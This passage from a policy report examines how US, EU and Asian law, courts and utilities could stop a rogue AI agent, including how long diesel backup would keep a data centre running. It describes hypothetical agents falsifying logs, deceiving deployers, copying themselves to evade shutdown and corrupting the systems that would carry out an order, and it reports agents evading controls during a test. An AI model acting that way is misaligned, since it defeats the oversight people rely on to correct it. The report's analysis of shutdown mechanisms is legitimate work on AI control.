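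CISA can give these orders without a declaration of war or emergency. There must be a known or reasonably suspected threat that puts an agency's information security at substantial risk. CISA can give the orders only to civilian federal agencies, but they cover systems that contractors run for those agencies. A department might therefore have to tell a cloud provider to shut down the machines the department rents. In the Brown scenario, CISA could advise the operator about a private tenant but couldn't order it to act.

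#### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump signed this order on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Perez quotes its statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

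The executive order sets up a voluntary scheme and contains no power to halt anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and that one official said any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. A president can't add a shutdown power simply by rewriting the order, because an executive order can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution already gives the president the power to do so.

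| Power | Who may act | Trigger | Whom it binds | Does it reach a private data centre? | Has anyone used it this way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to security | The company that receives the letter | No, only what the company supplies to foreigners | To force a model withdrawal, in June 2026 |
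| Section 706 | The president | For cable networks, a proclaimed state or threat of war | Owners of communication facilities | Its network links, perhaps; its servers, doubtfully | No |
| IEEPA | The president, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign connection | No; it has ended foreign companies' services |
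| Defense Production Act | The president and the departments that exercise the power | A need of national defence, in practice a shortage | Companies that can supply or hold what is needed | Possibly, on a literal reading of the regulations | No; it has restricted exports of medical supplies |
| CISA emergency directive | Homeland Security, through CISA | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | Civilian federal agencies | Only systems that it runs for an agency | Yes, for federal systems in 2020 |
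| Executive Order 14,409 | Nobody; it creates no power to stop | None | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | No | No |

### Going to court

If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, according to Colgan and colleagues. Judges already have the power to order an operator to stop, but they need a plaintiff with a legal claim.

The hospitals in the scenario could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims of hacking seek an injunction against whoever is responsible. The Act mainly covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and the deployer may not know what its agent is doing because it has been reading false logs. Victims should therefore send it evidence of what the agent is doing. If the deployer keeps the agent running after that, it will find it much harder to plead ignorance.

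The Justice Department can ask a court to halt a continuing fraud, and the agent's fake consulting fees look like one. But fraud requires a person who means to deceive. Negligence and public nuisance claims usually don't require intent, and a state attorney general could bring a nuisance case on behalf of everyone the agent is harming. The developer can also sue the deployer for breaking the terms of its licence.

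#### What the judge has to decide

Any of these parties could ask for a *temporary restraining order*, which keeps things from getting worse until the judge can hold a proper hearing. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), someone who wants an injunction before trial has to show four things, and judges apply much the same test to restraining orders:

- They will probably win the case.
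- They are likely to suffer harm that money can't repair.
- The balance of hardship favours them.
- An order is in the public interest.

A hospital that can't reach its patients' records should be able to show irreparable harm easily. The balance of hardship depends on how much the hospital asks the judge to shut down. Turning off one tenant's rack would mainly hurt the deployer, but turning off the whole building could interrupt another hospital's access to its records, so the judge would want to know why the narrower shutdown isn't enough.

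A judge can order a shutdown without hearing the other side, but only if sworn evidence shows that the damage would happen before the other side could respond. The order lasts up to 14 days and can normally be extended once for the same period. Private plaintiffs usually have to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, and a small hospital might not be able to cover the cost of idling a large data centre. The federal government doesn't have to put up any money.

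The colocation operator is harder to reach with a court order because it has done nothing wrong. A restraining order binds only the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it, so the safest course is to name the operator as a defendant. A federal court can also use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to make someone outside the case help carry out its orders. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

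#### How fast courts act, and who enforces the order

Judges can issue orders within hours. In March 2025, a federal judge in Washington issued a restraining order against deportations on the day the lawsuit was filed. Gathering the evidence is likely to take longer. Hugging Face would not have known whom to sue for the first nine days after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. An agent could also mislead the judge by falsifying logs, and Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents may be able to move to other machines before an order arrives.

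A company that disobeys a court's shutdown order is in contempt. The judge can fine it for each day of delay or jail the managers responsible, and US marshals can enforce the order in person. Marshals did something similar in 2011, after a federal court in Seattle let Microsoft seize the servers that controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They went with Microsoft's team to hosting companies in seven cities.

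A month later the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against another such network, Coreflood. The court allowed the government to replace the criminals' servers with its own and to send infected computers a command that stopped the malicious program. This may be the best precedent for stopping an AI agent, because it was quick and narrow, and owners could keep using their infected computers. It worked because investigators understood Coreflood well enough to know which command to send.

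Police can also take hardware with a search warrant. A judge has to find probable cause that the machines contain evidence of a crime or were used to commit one, but their owner doesn't have to be a suspect. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating a fraud against phone companies removed equipment from a data centre in Dallas. About 50 businesses lost service, by the owner's count. One of them, Liquid Motors, asked a judge for an emergency order to get its servers back, and the judge refused.

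A rogue AI agent's attack would look like ordinary hacking at first, so investigators could probably get a warrant to seize the machines running it. If it later emerged that no human had intended a crime, they might have trouble keeping the machines. A warrant is meant for collecting evidence, not for preventing harm, but it is the only power in this section that federal officers have used to remove racks of servers from a private data centre over the tenants' objections.

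### Broad readings, or a new law?

Lawyers who favour a broad reading of emergency statutes point out that Congress writes them in general terms because nobody can predict the next emergency. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president use IEEPA to cancel court claims on frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed American hostages. Judges are also reluctant to overrule a president's judgment about a security threat while the threat continues.

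Some critics of the June order still want the government to have this kind of power. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies that Amazon found a jailbreak, but argues that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal when it has a good reason, and should get some deference if it claims an emergency.

The opposing view has stronger support in recent cases. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include the power to tax them. If judges won't read a tariff power into a statute about foreign trade, they are unlikely to read a power to shut down data centres into a law about telephone exchanges. Since 2024, they have also had to interpret statutes for themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

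The older precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Several justices thought it important that Congress had earlier considered and rejected giving presidents such a power. The Defense Production Act once contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

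Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process if Washington is going to treat AI models as security assets "it can switch on and off". Anthropic had also asked for a statute. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" days after it disclaimed mandatory licensing.

TikTok is the best evidence that a specific law works better than emergency orders. After the 2020 emergency orders against the app failed in court, Congress passed a statute in 2024 that named TikTok and prohibited American companies from hosting it unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and the app was unavailable in the United States for about half a day. It came back because the incoming president promised not to enforce the law. Congress can therefore bind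 the companies that own the servers, but it can't make a president enforce such a law.

Those who read the existing powers broadly are right about the first night of an emergency. Anthropic thought the June order was wrong but obeyed it within five hours, long before any court could have ruled. Most large companies would probably do the same, so a legally doubtful letter can remove a model quickly if its developer controls every copy. The Brown scenario is different, because the deployer believes its agent is harmless and the colocation operator has contracts to honour. Their lawyers would ask which law requires them to turn the machines off, and none of the powers in the table clearly does. An official in that position should warn the companies and send lawyers to court at the same time.

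## Can a government or utility simply cut the electricity?

A utility can disconnect a large data centre within seconds. The electricity usually arrives through a substation built for the site, and a worker in the utility's control room can remotely open the circuit breakers there. If the site has a second feed, the worker has to open the breakers on that feed too. But the utility needs a lawful reason to disconnect the site, and the computers will probably keep running on the data centre's own generators.

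### Who may disconnect a site, and why

American utilities generally have to serve anyone in their area who pays, on terms that a state regulator approves. Those terms list the grounds for disconnection, such as unpaid bills, meter tampering, or equipment that endangers people or disturbs the neighbours' supply. A utility that cuts off a paying customer for some other reason risks a lawsuit and a penalty from the regulator. A data centre operator can ask the utility to disconnect it, but it could also turn off the computers itself.

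The utility takes instructions from a *grid operator*, which balances supply and demand across a region. PJM does this in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and ERCOT for most of Texas. State regulators can change the grounds for disconnection, though that normally takes months. The US Department of Energy can issue emergency orders.

Some of the safety grounds for disconnection are broad. Texas utilities may disconnect a customer without notice because of a "known dangerous condition". The International Building Code, a model that most American states and cities have adopted in some form, lets a local building official authorise disconnection to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. These rules are meant for bad wiring and unsafe buildings, although the code's wording, read literally, might also cover a computer attacking a hospital. Few utilities would cut power to a data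 centre because a building inspector was worried about an AI agent.

### Cuts that protect the grid

Grid operators use *load shedding* when demand threatens to exceed supply. They order utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole system doesn't collapse. Utilities try to spare hospitals and other critical users, but otherwise they don't consider what customers use the electricity for. They reconnect everyone once there is enough supply.

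Cutting electricity to dangerous AI would need a different trigger, based on what the computers were doing, and different restart conditions. The main American powers over large electricity users provide neither.

#### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most states in preparing to cut off data centres. The state's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, requires utilities to be able to curtail very large customers during load shedding and to install any equipment needed for this before connecting them. The rule applies to customers that connect to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, except for certain critical industrial and natural-gas facilities.

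A second power covers new or expanded sites of at least 75 megawatts whose backup generators can meet half or more of their demand. If ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves, it can tell the utility to require these customers either to run their generators or to reduce their consumption. A data centre can therefore comply by starting its generators and keep all its computers running.

The law also creates a voluntary programme that pays large customers to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. According to Mondaq's *SB 6 implementation shaping data center future in Texas*, the state regulator was expected to finish the detailed rules for connecting large sites by mid-2026. Nothing in the statute lets ERCOT or a utility act because of the software a customer runs.

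#### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies in wartime, or when the energy secretary finds an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes". A rogue AI agent might count as another cause. But the secretary may then order only temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, which are ways of getting power to people who need it. A government lawyer could argue that the power to direct delivery includes directing electricity away from someone, but that would stretch the text a long way.

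The department used section 202(c) on data centres in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. On January 24 it allowed ERCOT to call on their backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). Two days later it gave PJM the same power, for use as a last resort shortly before or during the most serious level of grid emergency. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records that PJM had applied for the order and that the department later extended it to February 2.

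The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). The Texas order exempted generators serving critical needs, including defence. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports that the other data centres, if asked, would have stopped drawing grid power and could have run their generators without the usual limits on emissions and noise. Neither grid operator asked them to do so.

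These orders were designed to take data centres off the grid while letting them keep operating. A similar order would not stop an AI agent, because the data centre would keep running it on diesel generators.

#### Reliability rules and attacks on the grid

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, once NERC has registered them. In March 2025 NERC was still asking whether large electricity users should have to register (Bauer, 2025, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*). The rules discussed since then would make data centres less likely to disconnect from the grid. After the mass disconnection in Virginia in July 2026, PJM began considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief faults (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Emanuel Bernabeu,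 who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that the sites were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the president declare a *grid security emergency* if, for example, a malicious electronic attack endangers the grid. The energy secretary can then order the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures for 15 days at a time. If an AI agent were attacking power companies, the secretary could try to make a utility disconnect the data centre it was running in.

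No president is known to have declared such an emergency. The section also requires a "malicious act", and lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether software can commit one when nobody intended harm. It protects only the grid, so it could not be used to protect a hospital. Still, it is the only one of these powers that might be used against a data centre because of what its computers were doing.

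### Why the Brown paper expects an order to fail

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" to the courts.

In the colocation scenario, officials would cut the power only after every less drastic response had failed. Those responses could fail in four ways. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may have no control over the system. The AI may be using the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that the AI is out of control.

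All four failures would normally be very unlikely to happen at once. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause them deliberately, by deceiving or coercing the people who might order a shutdown, or by corrupting the computer systems that would carry the order. That is the best argument for having a physical switch. But an AI capable of all this could probably also copy itself to another building. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. A power cut is therefore useful only against the fairly narrow range of systems that can defeat every other control but can't copy themselves elsewhere.

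The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the machines is hard because the victims see only network addresses and stolen accounts. Someone has to trace these to a cloud account or a tenant, and then to a building. The utility can't help much, since its customer is the building's operator and its meter measures the whole building's consumption.

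Part of the institutional problem is that authority is divided. Federal regulators oversee the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets, while states regulate service to most individual customers. If a federal official asked a utility to disconnect a data centre, the utility might therefore answer that this was a state matter, and the state regulator might answer that its rules didn't mention AI. Governors have broader emergency powers. California's governor, for example, can commandeer private property during a declared emergency. That power might extend to seizing a data centre, though using it against a malfunctioning AI agent would be new.

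Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. They describe their paper as a diagnosis and don't offer a plan of their own. They leave out international coordination and controls on the models themselves.

### When data centres lost the grid and kept running

The paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut. Northern Virginia has had at least three events of this kind since 2024. PJM puts the first two, in July 2024 and February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts each and describes the one in July 2026 as its largest. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by the blogger alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, about 70 data centres left the grid in the first event and about 40 in the second.

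*Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (theenergynewsbeat) reports that the local utility, Dominion Energy, stressed after the July 2026 event that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power. The equipment would react in much the same way to a deliberate cut, because it responds to the loss of voltage whatever the cause.

These events are good evidence that backup systems work at dozens of sites at once, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a long cutoff, because even the data centres that stayed on backup longest in 2024 returned to the grid after some hours.

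### How long the backup lasts

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over immediately. They usually last only minutes, but diesel generators can normally start within a minute. If the generators don't start, the computers stop when the batteries run out. This happened in the Google Cloud outage in which a faulty controller misread the supply.

After that, the data centre can run only as long as its fuel lasts. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings the industry uses to compare data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators store enough for a day or two and have contracts for more.

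A site that uses 50 megawatts, including cooling, could run on diesel generators for about 50 hours if its tanks held 180,000 gallons. A gallon of diesel contains 137,381 British thermal units, or about 40 kilowatt-hours, according to the US Energy Information Administration. A generator that turns 35 percent of that into electricity supplies about 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon. The site needs 50,000 kilowatt-hours every hour, so it would burn about 3,600 gallons an hour.

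The operator can stretch this by turning off most of the building:

| Computing and cooling left on | Fuel burned per hour | How long 180,000 gallons last |
|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | 3,600 gallons | 50 hours |
| 25 megawatts | 1,800 gallons | About 4 days |
| 5 megawatts | 360 gallons | About 3 weeks |
| 1 megawatt | 72 gallons | About 15 weeks |

The tank size and the efficiency are assumptions. The longer times are also high estimates, because generators are less efficient at low load and staff may have to move fuel between tanks. But an agent may need only a few racks of computers, so the diesel could last far longer than the headline figure.

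Officials could try to block fuel deliveries. A 7,500-gallon road tanker would power the full site for about two hours, so the site would need roughly 12 loads a day, which would be easy to spot at the gate. If the site drew only 1 megawatt, one tanker would last more than four days.

A data centre with its own power plant can keep running even longer, because a pipeline supplies the fuel. If the plant meets all the site's needs, the utility may have nothing to cut, and officials would have to persuade a gas company to stop the fuel supply instead. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has gas turbines, though Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* cites a person who said the turbines had developed cracks. Some small gas engines at other data centres have also broken. The strain is worst during training, when huge numbers of chips start and stop together.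 An agent using a model that has already been trained should strain the machinery less, so officials shouldn't count on a breakdown.

To stop the computers, someone has to turn off the generators and batteries as well. That equipment is on the operator's property, so officials need the operator's cooperation or legal authority to enter. With either one, they could probably turn off only the agent's rack.

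### What a complete cut would damage

If the generators start, a grid cut does little immediate harm. If officials disable the generators too, a colocation building's other tenants lose power along with the agent, perhaps including one that stores records for the hospitals under attack. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) also warns that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so the effects could spread beyond the building's customers.

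An abrupt loss of power can corrupt files that a computer is writing. A training run loses any progress since its last saved copy. Some old disks and power supplies won't start again. If the only accurate record of what the agent did was in the machines' memory, investigators may lose that too.

Warning the tenants would let them save their work and move urgent services elsewhere. It could also give the agent time to copy itself, particularly if it can read the tenants' email. If officials knew which network links the agent used, they could reduce this risk by cutting those links first and then giving the other tenants an hour to prepare.

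An AI agent may need only a small site, which can share its power line with homes and shops. To cut power to the site, the utility would have to black out those homes and shops too, or send a crew to disconnect the building.

The grid can also be disrupted when a large customer suddenly stops drawing power. Power stations briefly produce too much electricity, so frequency and voltage rise, as NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains. In July 2026 PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits, well within the 30 minutes NERC allows. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, had said that the two earlier events caused concern but no emergency, and that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts at once.

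PJM could easily absorb the loss of a single 50-megawatt site, which is less than 2 percent of the demand the grid lost in July. Disconnecting several of the largest AI campuses at once would be dangerous unless the grid operator had time to reduce generation first.

### Is it worth keeping as a last resort?

Cutting the electricity has an advantage over cutting the network as a way to stop an agent. Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking a data centre's network traffic means reaching many private companies, and that missing a single path is a problem. A building has far fewer sources of power than network paths, and staff can usually walk to all of them. Manual switches also keep working if the agent has corrupted the software.

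Large sites are hard to hide from a utility, which has to build the connection. Before a site is connected, a state could require a tested shutdown procedure that includes the site's generators. Texas already makes utilities install remote controls for new large customers, so its legislature could also allow those controls to be used to stop dangerous computing. It would have to choose an official who could judge the danger, since ERCOT's engineers don't need to know about AI models for their work.

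There are precedents for treating customers differently because of what their computers do. Hydro-Québec, a public utility in Canada, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining and can charge more to a customer that requested power for another purpose and then started mining.

China went much further in June 2021, when authorities in Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines within days. Other provinces also closed mines. The government had the legal authority to do this and used it, but the closures interrupted mining for only a few months. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half between May and July, then recovered by December as miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by September more than a fifth of the world's mining was in China again, much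 of it hidden.

The miners had to ship heavy machines abroad, but an AI agent may need only a copy of its program and access to a model to move. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the program connecting an agent to its model can be as short as 20 or 30 lines. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the program can switch to another company's, or to one in China. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That goes too far for most agents, because they would need working accounts with several providers and a way to pay them. Still, because an agent can switch models, cutting power to a building full of AI chips might not stop one whose program is on a cheap rented server elsewhere.

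Cutting the power makes more sense against a large training run than against an agent already in use. Training a leading model takes a huge number of closely connected chips, which nobody can move quickly. Some training sites also have little backup generation, because a run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut. A utility could stop such a run by opening a few breakers, if the law allowed it. For an agent already in use, a power cut is worth trying only when officials know which building it is in, have good reason to think there are no copies elsewhere, and can turn off the generators too.

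## What do AI laws in force say about stopping a running system?

A few AI-specific laws deal with stopping a system that is already running. Perez surveyed forty sets of rules and found a binding provision of this kind in only seven.

He counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, made a company carry one out, or required developers to build in a means of halting the system. The halt could apply to the AI system or to a service that uses it. Suspending one user's account didn't count, because the system keeps running for everybody else. Duties to report an incident didn't count either.

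The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. The test for inclusion was broad, as the Californian law shows. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the company that licensed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system, but other customers can keep using theirs.

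The count of seven out of forty makes the law look weaker than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which mostly require operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. About a dozen more are standards, company policies and voluntary commitments, which were unlikely to bind anyone. Seven of the remaining fifteen or so qualify. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of those are stronger. In 2021, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the car company Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit.

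Of the seven laws, only the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of Korea's two are aimed at a system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service, a flow of information or one customer's use. None of the forty laws covers the servers an AI system runs on, their chips or their power supply. None provides for stopping an agent in several places at once or specifies who may allow it to restart.

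AI laws therefore allow an official to act because of what an AI is doing, but not to shut down the data centre running it. Electricity laws give officials power over the data centre, but not for that reason.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, and AI built into some products that EU safety law covers, such as lifts. The hacking agent in the Brown scenario probably fits none of these categories, because the deployer sells it for commercial cyber operations.

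AI that runs a data centre might count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. Amendments made in 2026 narrowed that term, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that a system meant solely to optimise performance or automate a task is not a safety component. Google's cooling software would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because it saves energy while other controls enforce the safety limits. An AI system that controls a data centre's fire alarms would probably still be covered.

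Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. It requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to let the person overseeing the system halt it "in a safe state" using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act doesn't define a safe state. If an agent is stopped after sending half of a batch of payments, it isn't obvious whether the safe course is to send the rest, reverse the ones already sent or leave the batch half done.

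The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system may press the stop button. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to make them press it.

Article 26 goes further and requires the deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. But the provider writes the instructions, and the deployer gets no independent means of finding the danger. A deployer that trusted false logs, like the one in the Brown scenario, would see no reason to suspend its use. If a deployer did suspend its use, the system would still be running for other customers.

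Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

If the companies don't act, a *market surveillance authority* can. Each EU country has at least one, and it is the same kind of regulator that takes unsafe toys off the shelves. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act can tell the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

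These powers mainly concern whether a company may sell a system. They can also be used on a system that is already running, because the Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of the system. An authority can set a deadline shorter than 15 working days, but it must evaluate the system first, so the procedure suits a biased hiring tool much better than an agent that is hacking into hospitals' computers.

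The duty to act can also fall on a company that doesn't control the servers the system runs on. If a hospital group buys a high-risk diagnostic system and retrains it so heavily that the law treats the result as a substantial modification, the hospital group becomes the provider of the new version. The original developer is no longer the provider, even if the system still runs on its servers. The developer must give the new provider "reasonably expected technical access", but Perez reads this as help with proving that the system meets the Act's requirements, not with stopping it.

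The companies involved must notify one another and the authority of problems, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Providers' deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

### Which EU duties apply now

The stop button isn't compulsory yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main reasons, according to the Official Journal, were delays in preparing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise them.

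artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the new starting dates for the stop button as December 2, 2027, for the uses named in the Act, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Articles 20 and 26 are in the same part of the Act and moved with it. The public authorities' powers are in a different chapter, which kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026, under *Article 113* as amended.

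| Provision | Who acts | What it can stop | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, stop button | The provider builds it; the deployer's staff use it | The high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 20, corrective action | The provider | The high-risk system, by disabling or recalling it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26, suspension | The deployer | Its own use of the high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
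| Articles 79 and 82, market surveillance | A national authority | Sale of the system; its use, through a recall | Since August 2026 |
| Article 93, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The model's availability in the EU | Since August 2026 |

The authorities already have enforcement powers, but most of the duties they would enforce don't yet apply to companies. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so a company could argue that Article 82 doesn't apply to any system before December 2027. Until then, Article 79 is more useful because an authority can use it against systems that the Act bans, such as those that manipulate people in harmful ways.

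### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The models behind products like ChatGPT come under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

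The Commission can take milder steps first. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures.

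The official text of *Article 93*, on the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission ask for safety fixes under the clause on systemic risk only after an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so the measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", as every measure under the article must be. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because the provider could challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

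An order under Article 93 would require the provider to stop offering the model in the EU, but the same data centres could keep running it for customers elsewhere. If the provider had published the weights, a recall could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

There is no sign that the Commission has used this power. Perez discusses Article 93 at some length without giving an example of its use, but he was writing in October 2026, when the power was only two months old. The Commission may well prefer to secure binding commitments and use Article 93 only as a threat.

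### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws differ in who may give the order, what has to happen first and what stops.

| Law | Who orders the stop | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system, and services it provides to others |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the Act, found by an investigation | Whatever breaks the law, which may be the service |
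| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer or provider; a state agency "when necessary" | A serious incident | The system |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | The state authority for AI | The authority's finding that a system may cause serious harm | Systems that were in use before March 2026 |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | The provider for content; regulators for the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | The illegal output; the service |
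| China, rules of 2026 on human-like AI | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach | The service |

Korea's "emergency shutdown" comes closest to an emergency power among these laws. Officials don't have to prove that the company broke a rule, and it must comply with a request unless it has "good cause" not to. In the Brown scenario, an agency head could send the request directly to the deployer. If hospitals were reporting that patients were in danger, the deployer's belief in its false logs might not count as good cause.

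But Korean law doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister can publish technical details and recommend that companies adopt them. The provision dates from 2020, and Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work. Perez also doubts that a power shared by the head of every central agency, with no organisation to support it, could work in an emergency. Each agency might wait for another to act.

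The request can go to people who develop or use the technology or provide services with it. That probably includes a cloud company that serves an AI model to customers. A colocation operator, which only houses the machines, is harder to include.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national AI law. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and help. The state can also order a suspension itself after an incident, without waiting for the company to fail to act. It can act before an incident only against systems that predate the law. These have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and until then the authority can have one suspended or shut down because of the harm it might do. As the law is worded,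 this preventive power ends with the transition period, so by 2028 Vietnam will have less power to act before an incident than it has now.

China's rules are mainly about controlling information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model, for example by retraining. Regulators can suspend the whole service, usually after warnings and an order to correct the breach. Newer rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on July 15, 2026. Under these, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. No other law in the survey links stopping a system to preserving evidence.

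Neither set of Chinese rules fits the Brown scenario well. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, but the agent works for one company. Chinese officials could probably do more than these rules provide for. In 2021, Sichuan's authorities had cryptocurrency mines cut off without needing a law about mining software.

### Reports without a power to halt

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers of the most powerful models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. They allow fines for failing to report, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a model.

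A critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. Nobody was hurt, so the answer depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the definition requires. They evaded its controls, but during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception for evaluations applied. A regulator could answer that ExploitGym tested whether models could find security flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

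| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Power to stop the model | None | None |

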